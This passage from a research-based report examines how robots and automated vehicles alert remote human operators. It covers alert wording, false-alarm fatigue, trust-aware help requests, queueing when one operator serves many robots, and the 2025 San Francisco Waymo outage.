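They also found the explanation too long to read while acting. Christensen and colleagues' published prompts limit each part of an explanation to 15 words, but the sea-trial explanation they reproduce has several parts and runs to nearly 50 words. They didn't test a shorter version. Five people and one scenario are too few to show how common these problems are, but the remedies take little work. On a mobile manipulator, the software can outline the printer's left wall in the camera image and keep a line of text on the screen showing who is in control.

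Specialists in remotely operated cars also gave high ratings to information about control. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf and Diermeyer, 2025), nine experts rated 57 pieces of information as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2) at each stage of a handover. Four of them considered remote assistance, in which the operator guides the car with high-level commands. For the stage when the operator is helping, all four rated the camera video, the car's speed, who has control and which kind of control is active as necessary. The car's predicted path averaged 1.75 and network delay 1.5.

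In an online test, 36 people guided a car by clicking through photographs of a street. They rated the display showing who has control at only 1.47. Wolf and Diermeyer suggest that this information seemed less relevant because the task involved no real driving. The sea trial suggests that people miss it once a real vehicle is moving.

The experts were less enthusiastic about explanations of the automation's behaviour. The four who considered remote assistance rated them 0.5 at every stage. The five who considered remote driving rated them 1.4 during the handover to the operator but only 0.6 once the operator was driving. An explanation may be worth showing at the start and hiding afterwards. However, the experts were rating information that stays on the screen, not the text of a brief alert.

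The online test also compared a fixed display with one that showed less while the car drove itself. With the simpler display, average task time fell from 76.7 to 64.8 seconds and usability scores rose from 68.5 to 76.6 out of 100. But everyone used the fixed display first, then repeated the same scenario with the simpler one, so practice could explain both improvements. A third of the participants saw no difference between the displays.

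### Drawing the risk

Software can produce most of the picture from the plan and the scan, as ADAMMS 2.0 does when it simulates a motion. Such a simulation can mislead the operator here because it puts the wall exactly where the map does. The simulated gripper clears the wall by 20 mm in every replay, whether the real risk is 2.3% or 20%. ADAMMS 2.0 also marks arm postures green or red, and it would mark these green.

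The display has to draw the error as well, so that the operator can see the risk. It could add a translucent band to the wall, two standard deviations deep. If the standard deviation is 10 mm, the band is 20 mm deep and just touches the gripper; if it is 5 mm, the band leaves a 10 mm gap. Space that the camera hasn't seen needs its own colour, because it otherwise looks empty. The operator can check a still image of the tightest point more quickly than an animation of the whole motion.

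The software can find the main cause of the risk by removing one source of error at a time and recalculating. In the printer example, removing the sensor noise lowers the risk from 2.3% to 1.1%, while removing the heading error lowers it to 0.003%. The alert should therefore name the heading error. The operator can check this kind of explanation because it comes from the same calculation as the risk.

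After a slipped part or a sudden obstruction, the operator needs a short replay. The robot can keep the last few seconds of video in memory and send them only with an alert. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) uses replays that start five seconds before an event and end half a second after it. The software is for helping operators explain why they looked from one robot's video to another's, so five seconds is only a starting point for alerts and hasn't been tested for them. *Attune* also labels a robot's activity at several levels, from its overall goal down to its current action and the state of its joints. An alert usually needs the goal and the action ("fetch a finished part", "reach into the printer") and can leave out the joint angles. The video needs to be clearly labeled as a replay, or the operator may think the stopped arm is still moving.

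### When the explanation is wrong

A language model can explain problems that no formula covers, but its explanation can sound sensible even when the model has missed the problem. Christensen and colleagues tested vision-language models on 40 harbour scenes, some of them edited to add hazards. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1 on whether they identified the hazard, understood its implications and proposed a suitable action. Among the worst quarter of answers, the average score was 0.16 for the hazard and 0.33 for the action. Some of these answers recommended slowing down or keeping clear without identifying the hazard. That is usually good advice at sea, so the text gave little sign that the model had missed a hazard such as a diver's flag.

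About 64% of the answers about diver's flags fell into that worst quarter, compared with 1.4% of the answers about fires. A distracted operator is also much more likely to overlook a small flag than a fire, so the operator would most need the explanations about flags, which were the least reliable.

A correct description doesn't guarantee a good plan. The best model's descriptions scored 0.87 on average. When the models chose among up to 16 options, the best one's choice was acceptable to most human raters in 68% of scenes. Always staying put would have been acceptable in 45%.

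Monitors that name a cause, like the one built by Ahmed and colleagues, have similar trouble with robot arms. Suppose someone has pushed the printer 2 cm to the left, but the alert lists a loose cable as the cause. The operator sees a cable in the picture, decides it is harmless and approves the path. A bare "risk 2.3%" would at least have left the operator looking for the cause.

The alert can reduce this danger by separating measurements from guesses. "Clearance 20 mm" comes from the scan, while "possibly a loose cable" comes from a model. The alert should outline the supposed cable so that the operator can see which object the label refers to. The software must also be able to report that the cause is unknown. Otherwise, it will name a cause even when it has no good evidence for one.

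### Wording a request

In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) studied how a robot should phrase a request to a person who hasn't been following its work. They used the furniture-assembling robots that also appear in the later paper by Knepper and colleagues. The software starts with the action it wants from the person, generates many possible sentences and estimates how a listener would interpret each one. A sentence's score is the estimated probability that the listener will choose the right action:

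score = fit to the wanted action / total fit to all possible actions

Suppose one white table leg is on a black table, another is on the floor, and the robot needs the one on the table. With illustrative numbers, "Give me the white leg" might fit both legs at 0.9, so its score is 0.9/1.8 = 50%. "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" might fit the right leg at 0.8 and the wrong one at 0.1, so its score is 0.8/0.9 = 89%. The longer request scores higher, even though it fits the right leg slightly less well, because it fits the wrong leg much less well.

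Tellex and colleagues tested the requests online. People saw a picture of a scene and a request, then chose which of five videos showed the requested action.

| Request | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| "Help me" | 21% |
| Fixed template with part numbers | 47% |
| Sentence that best fits the wanted action | 52% |
| Sentence chosen with the listener model | 64% |
| Written by a person | 94% |

People would be right 20% of the time by guessing, so "Help me" gave them no information about what to do. The listener model helped a great deal, but a human writer still did far better. Many people confused "near the black table" with "under the black table".

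In a second experiment, 16 people worked on their own assembly task and helped real robots only when asked. Half heard "Please help me" and half heard the specific requests. The share of interventions without an error was 57% with the vague request and 78% with the specific ones. Eventual success also rose from 70% to 80%, and average time fell from 33 to 25 seconds for requests that didn't involve handing a part to the robot, but both differences could be due to chance. People could try several actions within the 60-second limit, so those who heard the vague request often still succeeded. A wrong first attempt could cause expensive damage when the gripper is inside a printer.

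The helpers were in the same room as the robots and could look around. A remote operator sees only what the cameras show, possibly from several angles, so "the left wall" could mean the wall on the robot's left or the one on the left of the picture. An outline around the wall removes this ambiguity, and so can a listener model that accounts for the operator's camera view.

### Getting the operator's attention

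A well-written alert is useless if the operator doesn't notice it. In *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, Ezeagba (2025) tested warnings that used sight, sound or touch, alone or in pairs, on distracted people. They sat in a tractor cab and searched the internet on one monitor while a simulated crop sprayer ran on another below it.

Among single warnings, visual ones worked best for response time, comprehension and judging urgency, and 84% of participants preferred them. Tactile warnings did worst. This result depends on where people were looking. The two monitors were side by side, but an operator who has turned away from the desk won't see a flashing border.

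Adding a second sense made warnings easier to perceive, but the experiments gave conflicting results about which one to add. In a quiet setting, people responded faster to warnings combining sight and touch than to those combining sight and sound, but with tractor noise there was no significant difference. In a later experiment, people without farming experience responded faster to sight and sound. A control room could therefore start with a visual alert plus a sound, and test vibration with its own operators if the room is noisy or already full of alarms.

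### What the operator can send back

The responses differ in how much of the operator's time, skill and network connection they use. The times below are rough estimates for the printer example, not measurements.

| Response | Operator's time | Data sent to the robot | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan | 5–30 seconds | Yes or no | Judging one path |
| Choose among plans | 10–60 seconds | The number of a plan | Comparing risks and side effects |
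| Add an intermediate goal | 30 seconds to 2 minutes | A position and an orientation | Knowing where the arm can reach |
| Teleoperate | Several minutes | A continuous stream of commands | Steering an arm by camera |

The pictures sent to the operator use much more bandwidth than the commands sent back. Three minutes of video at 4 megabits per second come to 90 megabytes, while a still image and a drawing of the path might need only one megabyte. Delay matters less for simpler responses. A two-second delay in an approval only makes the robot wait two seconds longer, but the same delay makes it very hard to steer a gripper past a wall. Because the scene can change before an approval arrives, the approval should apply only to the plan and scan that the operator saw. If a new scan doesn't match the one the operator saw, the robot has to request approval again.

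Contreras and colleagues note in their review that manual operation of mobile manipulators takes considerable training and concentration, and is more prone to error than semi-autonomous operation. Teleoperation is therefore best kept for cases where the planner cannot find an acceptable path. Even then, the changeover needs care. Wolf and Diermeyer's experts described a sequence in which the car first reaches a safe state, the operator assesses the situation, and the car then approves the takeover. They left open whether the operator must request control or the car should switch over automatically.

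Developers of automated cars are also moving from steering towards commands. For *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), Tener and Lanir designed a touchscreen on which an operator gives a car high-level guidance and the car carries out the manoeuvre. Their prototype has 175 screens and covers three difficult traffic situations. According to Wolf and Diermeyer, 14 experts in remote operation gave it good usability scores, but which parts of the display accounted for the scores couldn't be determined from the test.

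The best comparison of direct control with choosing actions on a screen, for a robot with arms, is in *Design of a High-level Teleoperation Interface*, by White, Bisland and colleagues. Twenty-five people used a mobile humanoid to stack three cups in a pyramid, once with a gamepad that controlled its movements directly and once with a screen on which they chose what to pick up and where to put it. The order was random. People were significantly faster with the screen, and it scored better on every measure of workload.

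White and colleagues then made the robot misplace its grasp in 15%, 30% or 45% of attempts. When the software detected a failed grasp, it offered three choices: try again, continue or cancel. "Continue" was for false alarms, because up to 30% of the detected errors could be due to the camera losing sight of a cup's marker. The task took longer as errors became more common, but frustration was the only workload measure that rose significantly. At error rates up to 30%, 19 of the 25 people still preferred the screen, and only one more switched to the gamepad at 45%.

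High-level control can therefore work well with an unreliable robot if the operator's options include the right remedy, as they did in this experiment. If each attempt to pick up a cup fails independently 45% of the time, the robot needs 1.8 attempts on average, and pressing "try again" takes little effort. But a gripper stuck behind a printer's door would fail the same way every time, and the operator would need an option that changes the plan. Nearly all the participants had a technical background, so the results may not carry over to other operators.

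### How much the operator's expertise matters

An intermediate goal helps only if the operator chooses it well. For *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot, without an arm, as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had intermediate knowledge of robotics and five were experienced. Everyone saw the same recordings, in which the robot eventually got stuck or took a poor route. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation from that point to measure how much of the tunnel the robot would have explored.

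Novices intervened earlier than the others, often as soon as the robot stopped moving. Experienced operators gave it more time to free itself. Their waypoints also directed the robot away from trouble, while in one tunnel the novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow passage. The robot explored significantly more with help from the experienced and intermediate groups than on its own, but not significantly more with help from novices.

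The novices didn't seem to realise this. They rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced operators' 6.8, while the intermediates rated theirs at 4.2. Ratings were missing for eight of the 27 people. The evidence on timing and waypoints is also weaker than the reported significance suggests, because the analysis treats the 108 interventions as independent although each person made four.

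The timing results apply mainly to operators who watch continuously, as these participants did, but the quality of the help matters for on-call operators too. A mobile manipulator should therefore treat an operator's waypoint as a suggestion, plan a path through it and show the new risk before moving, as ADAMMS 2.0 does. Even an overconfident novice will then see when a waypoint has increased the risk, for example from 2.3% to 6%.

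In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one, and only a few people noticed and corrected the choice. An alert at that junction could have directed their attention to the one decision where they could help. All but two participants said they would help if the robot asked, and most preferred an explicit request to spotting the problem themselves. Jiang and colleagues describe this preference as strongest among novices, but they found no significant effect of expertise.

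## How false alarms, trust and several robots change the operator's response

A threshold that works well in a test of one task can fail over a whole shift. The developer sets it assuming that the operator is free to answer and looks at every alert, but by mid-afternoon the operator may have dismissed thirty false alarms and have three other robots waiting.

In the earlier base-rate example, only about 27% of calls were real. The operator soon learns that most calls need only a press of the "approve" button. A robot in a safe hold doesn't move until it gets an answer, so the operator can't ignore the call forever, but they can put it off or approve the plan without looking at the picture. An unexamined approval is worse than no alarm, because the robot then carries out a risky plan with a person's permission.

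Very rare alarms leave the operator with too little practice. Suppose a robot does 20 jobs a day and needs manual steering in one job out of 500. An operator with one such robot takes over about once every 25 working days. Volunteers who tried ADAMMS 2.0 were clearly faster on their second attempt, so practice matters, and an operator can lose some of that skill in a month. An operator who serves ten robots gets ten times the practice. If the operator has only one robot, the employer can schedule practice sessions in simulation.

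### How often people answer unreliable alarms

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments in which 256 people worked in the simulated control room of a chemical plant. Participants did sums to order chemicals while an alarm system inspected about six containers a minute. After each red or green light, they had five seconds to send the container back for rework or let it pass. They gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one.

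Every group used the same alarm, which caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. Only the share of faulty containers differed between groups, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. Everyone practised on 100 containers, and the experimenters then told them exactly how reliable the alarm was.

In the first experiment, people had no way to check an alarm. By the second block of trials, people whose alarms were true 10% of the time answered about 16% of them. Those with 70% or 90% true alarms answered nearly all of them. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, and another 16 answered some and ignored the rest.

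Ignoring these alarms was a sensible way to earn points, because a missed fault lost no more points than needless rework. It would be a bad habit for an operator guarding a $2,000 printer, because a missed failure there does far more harm than a call.

Unreliable alarms also slow people down. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were. In the base-rate example, 27% of alarms are true, which is close to the rate at which people responded slowly.

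The second experiment let 80 people check each alarm against an image that was always right. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do sums. People ignored almost none of the alarms. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, they checked nearly all of them and made the right decision after 98% of alarms. The groups with 70% and 90% true alarms did worse, at 82% and 87%, because they often sent containers back without checking. Checking took time from the other task. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, people completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

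Making the check take about 14 seconds changed little in the third experiment. Giving people another task at the same time had a larger effect in the fourth experiment, where 3 of the 12 people in the group with 10% true alarms ignored more than 90% of the alarms.

An alert that includes a clear picture of the tightest point lets a remote operator make the same kind of quick check. But an operator with several robots waiting is like the participants in the fourth experiment, so adding robots may bring back the habit the picture was meant to prevent. The participants were students, and in the first experiment they worked in blocks of about 13 minutes. The effect could be larger over an eight-hour shift.

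### Alarms that state how likely the danger is

A graded alarm has several levels, each with its own probability that the danger is real. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared three systems in the same simulated plant, with 44 students who had no way to check an alarm. Of the 100 containers, 30 were faulty. Every system flagged 68 containers, but the graded ones grouped them by how likely a fault was.

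| System | Signal | Share that were true | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

People made fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with the single alarm, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults didn't change significantly, because about 15 of the 29 real faults that the three-stage system flagged got only a yellow signal, and people answered fewer than a quarter of the yellow signals (see table).

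When the alarm had four stages, people treated yellow almost like green. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspect that a single alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well. They cite an experiment in which a higher threshold made people more likely to act on alarms without changing the overall number of misses. A developer whose operators ignore calls should try raising the threshold before adding colours.

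Graded alarms may be more useful to a robot than to a chemical plant, because the robot can respond to a yellow signal itself by slowing down or taking another look, and call the operator only if the signal turns red. But the grades are of little use if the risk score isn't calibrated.

### Asking according to the person's trust

A robot can also adapt its requests to how much the person trusts it. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, tested this with a simulated mobile manipulator that moved objects from grocery shelves to its bin. A supervisor watched through several camera views. For each object, the robot either tried by itself or asked the supervisor to steer the arm with a joystick. If the robot tried, the supervisor could interrupt and take over.

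The robot succeeded 97% of the time when the path to an object was clear (easy) and 75% of the time when an obstacle was in the way (hard). The team earned three points if the robot succeeded alone, one if it asked for help, and none if the supervisor interrupted. The team lost four points if the robot failed.

On a hard object, an uninterrupted attempt is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, slightly more than the one point for asking. If the supervisor interrupts with probability *i*, the attempt is worth only

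1.25 × (1 − *i*)

This falls below one point when *i* exceeds 20%. The robot therefore has to predict whether the supervisor will let it work, which depends on trust.

Mangalindan and colleagues modeled how trust changes using data from 33 students, each of whom supervised 71 attempts while the robot asked for help at random. Their model assumes that trust is either high or low, and that the robot can't observe it directly but can infer it from what has happened so far. A supervisor with high trust interrupted 6% of attempts on hard objects, and one with low trust interrupted 57%. A failure on an easy object turned high trust into low trust 71% of the time, compared with 33% for a failure on a hard one. Success on a hard object turned low trust back into high trust 64% of the time, while success on an easy one never did.

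Asking for help on a hard object also seemed to restore trust, with an estimated probability of 13%, but the standard error is 17 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero.

From this model, Mangalindan and colleagues computed the policy that earns the most points over many attempts. The robot never asks on easy objects. On hard ones, it asks if it puts the probability that trust is high at 0.73 or less. The points for a single attempt give nearly the same threshold. If *b* is the probability that trust is high, the chance of an interruption is

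*i* = 0.06*b* + 0.57(1 − *b*)

and this passes 20% when *b* falls below about 0.73. The policy therefore asks mainly to avoid being interrupted now, and the hope of building trust for later seems to have little effect on the threshold.

The simpler policy ignored trust. Across all the students, supervisors interrupted 18% of attempts on hard objects. This made an attempt worth 1.02 points, just above the value of asking, so the simpler robot never asked. A new group of 18 people worked with both robots, in random order, for 40 objects each. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the simpler one. Average trust, measured by a questionnaire, was 44 before the experiment, 50.7 after the trust-aware robot and 44.9 after the simpler one.

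The comparison leaves out the simple policy of asking for help on every hard object. By the first experiment's estimates, a robot that did this would score about 76 points over 40 objects, so the gain from tracking trust may be closer to 8 points than to 15. *On Trust-aware Assistance-seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2023), an earlier version of the work, did compare the trust-aware policy with this one. The trust-aware policy did better there too, but only five people took part in that comparison.

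This supervisor was watching all the time, and most of the benefit came from avoiding interruptions. An on-call operator doesn't interrupt, so *i* is zero and an attempt on a hard object is always worth 1.25 points. Under the same scoring, the robot would do best never to ask. The policy also makes the robot ask less when trust is high, which is when a supervisor is least likely to catch a mistake. If a failure can injure somebody, high trust is a poor reason to skip a call.

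### One operator, several robots

An operator who serves several robots can be slow to answer even if they trust every alarm. Suppose each robot calls three times an hour at random moments. A call takes one minute on average, but the durations are random too, with many short calls and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). With *N* robots, the operator is busy for a share *ρ* = 3*N*/60 of the time. In queueing theory, the average wait before the operator starts on a call is then

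*W* = *s* × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)

where *s* is the average length of a call, here one minute.

| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 16 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The operator with 18 robots still has six free minutes an hour, but only when no robot is calling. Going from 16 robots to 18 more than doubles the wait for the operator.

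The formula assumes that calls arrive at the same rate however many robots are stopped, but a robot in a safe hold makes no new calls, so the queue can't be longer than the fleet. If each robot calls three times per hour of working time, the average wait is about 3 minutes with 20 robots and 9 minutes with 30. Overload leaves more of the robots idle. About 17 of 20 robots are working at any moment, compared with about 20 of 30, so the extra ten add only about three robots' worth of work.

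A few long calls lengthen the wait even when the average call length stays the same. If nine calls in ten take half a minute and the tenth needs 5.5 minutes of teleoperation, the average is still one minute, but the wait with 16 robots rises from 4 minutes to 6.5. If two operators both answer calls from all 32 robots instead of taking 16 each, the average wait falls by more than half, to 1.8 minutes.

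Lowering one robot's threshold makes the others wait longer. If a lower threshold makes one of the 16 robots call nine times an hour instead of three, the total rises from 48 calls an hour to 54. By the simple formula, the average wait rises from 4 minutes to 9 for every robot.

The cost rule can account for this through *H*, the cost of a call. With 16 robots, a robot that makes one extra call waits 4 minutes, and the others wait about 20 minutes longer in total. If a stopped robot costs $2 a minute, as in the earlier example, *H* rises from $10 to $58, and the threshold at the $2,000 printer rises from 1.5% to 3.9%. With 10 robots, the threshold would be only 1.8%. A threshold calculated for a robot with its own operator is therefore too low for a busy fleet, and the right value changes whenever robots or operators are added.

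### Which call to answer first

Answering calls in order of arrival treats all robots equally but can delay urgent calls. Suppose a quarter of the calls from the 16 robots are urgent, and the operator takes these first after finishing the current call. Urgent calls wait 1 minute on average and the others 5. The overall average is still 4 minutes, because changing the order doesn't give the operator any more time.

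Urgency should depend on the consequences of waiting, which may have little to do with the risk estimate. A robot that is blocking a fire exit with a 3% collision risk should get help before one that has parked safely with a 20% risk. The length of the call also matters. Suppose robot A costs $6 a minute while it waits and needs three minutes of help, and robot B costs $4 a minute and needs one. If the operator helps A first, B's wait costs $12. If the operator helps B first, A's wait costs $6. To keep the total cost low, the operator should divide each robot's waiting cost per minute by the minutes of help it needs, and start with the highest result. Calls with a hard deadline, such as one about a tilted open container, have to come first.

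Software that shows the operator only the most urgent call can make them slower to notice failures. Chien, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams*, gave people a search-and-rescue task with several robots. Some saw every alarm, and others saw only the most urgent one. The two groups searched equally large areas and found equally many victims, but people who saw every alarm noticed robot failures and victims on camera faster. Showing all the calls in a sorted list is therefore a safer design than showing one at a time.

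### Alerts about the whole team

A robot that estimates only its own risk can't predict that its delay will disrupt another robot's task. Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues (2019) designed alerts for this kind of problem in *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams*. The alerts are meant for disaster sites where robots explore several square kilometres and can communicate with their supervisor only near a few beacons. The supervisor gives each robot a long set of instructions, such as "explore this area, rescue any disabled robot you see, then meet robot 3".

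The software turns each set of instructions into a state machine, which lists what the robot might do next and under what conditions. When a robot returns with new information, the software simulates the rest of the mission many times, including how the robots affect one another. The supervisor chooses in advance which situations to be warned about, such as a robot entering a risky region or two robots missing a meeting. The software sends an alert if the share of simulations with that situation passes a threshold. In one example, the breakdown of one robot lowered a second robot's chance of making its meeting by up to 41%, depending on where and when the first broke down.

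Ordinary simulation takes many runs to estimate the probability of a rare event. For example, one badly worded instruction could trap a robot in a loop of failed rescue attempts. This happened in three of 20,000 simulations, an estimated probability of 0.00015. The software can instead force the events that lead to the loop, measure how often the loop follows, and multiply that rate by the probability of those events. This gave an estimate of 0.00013 with only 500 simulations. Some situations don't require probabilities, because if no sequence of instructions can take a robot back to a disabled teammate, the software can report to the supervisor with certainty that the rescue won't happen.

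Al-Hussaini and colleagues tested the 2019 framework only in simulation, without human supervisors, and left the choice of thresholds to later work. Al-Hussaini, Guan and colleagues studied human supervisors in *Assessing the Impact of Alerts on the Human Supervisor's Decision-Making Performance* (2024). By then, the alerts included suggested tasks for the robots. Supervisors who received alerts decided faster and achieved better mission results. People who trusted automation more performed better with the alerts.

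In a factory, the same kind of simulation could show that a robot stuck at one printer will leave three others without parts in ten minutes. That would be a good reason to move its call up the list.

### When many robots call at once

The queue calculation assumes that calls are independent, but robots in one building share lighting, maps, a network and often the same learned policy. If the lights fail or a software update changes how the robots see glossy surfaces, they may all become uncertain in the same minute. The average wait was 1 minute with ten robots calling independently. If all ten call together and each needs one minute of the operator's time, the average wait is 4.5 minutes and the last robot waits 9.

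An average false-alarm rate can hide days when false alarms are frequent. If a robot fleet does the same number of tasks each day, and has no false alarms for 19 days and then one on every task on the 20th, its average rate is 5%. A developer who plans staffing from that average will have far too few operators on the 20th day.

The best-documented case comes from driving. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

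KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported from a city hearing that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer, and that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (SFCTA, 2026), the county transportation authority's summary of the hearing, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually. Waymo's cars also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires.

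Each request was reasonable for one car at one dark traffic signal. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution during its early deployment, and says the rule worked during smaller outages. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

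The stopped cars also blocked one another. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that some cars may have to move before others can, which is hard to arrange if remote assistance treats each car as independent. Mobile manipulators in a narrow aisle could have the same problem, and the robot at the front may not be the one that called first.

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, and it told the hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems. A robot fleet could likewise group calls that have the same cause, so that the operator answers one question ("The lights in aisle 3 are out. Switch to the laser scanner?") instead of sixteen. This saves a lot of time, but a wrong answer then goes to all sixteen robots, so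 each robot should still check its own plan before it moves.

### How many robots per operator

Companies often describe remote help by the number of machines per operator. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The agents answer requests rather than watch the cars continuously, and the car can reject their advice.

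The ratio means little without the number and length of the calls. If every car were on the road and each request took one minute, 1.4 requests per car per hour would fully occupy 70 agents. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo and six other driverless-vehicle companies answered written questions from US Senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed how often remote staff step in. The companies' response times and required operator qualifications varied widely.

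A factory manager can use the same arithmetic to check a robot-arm supplier's promise. If the supplier promises one operator for 50 robots and each call takes a minute, each robot must average fewer than 1.2 calls an hour, and well below that to keep waits short. The manager should ask for the call rate, the average and longest call times, and the longest wait on the worst day.
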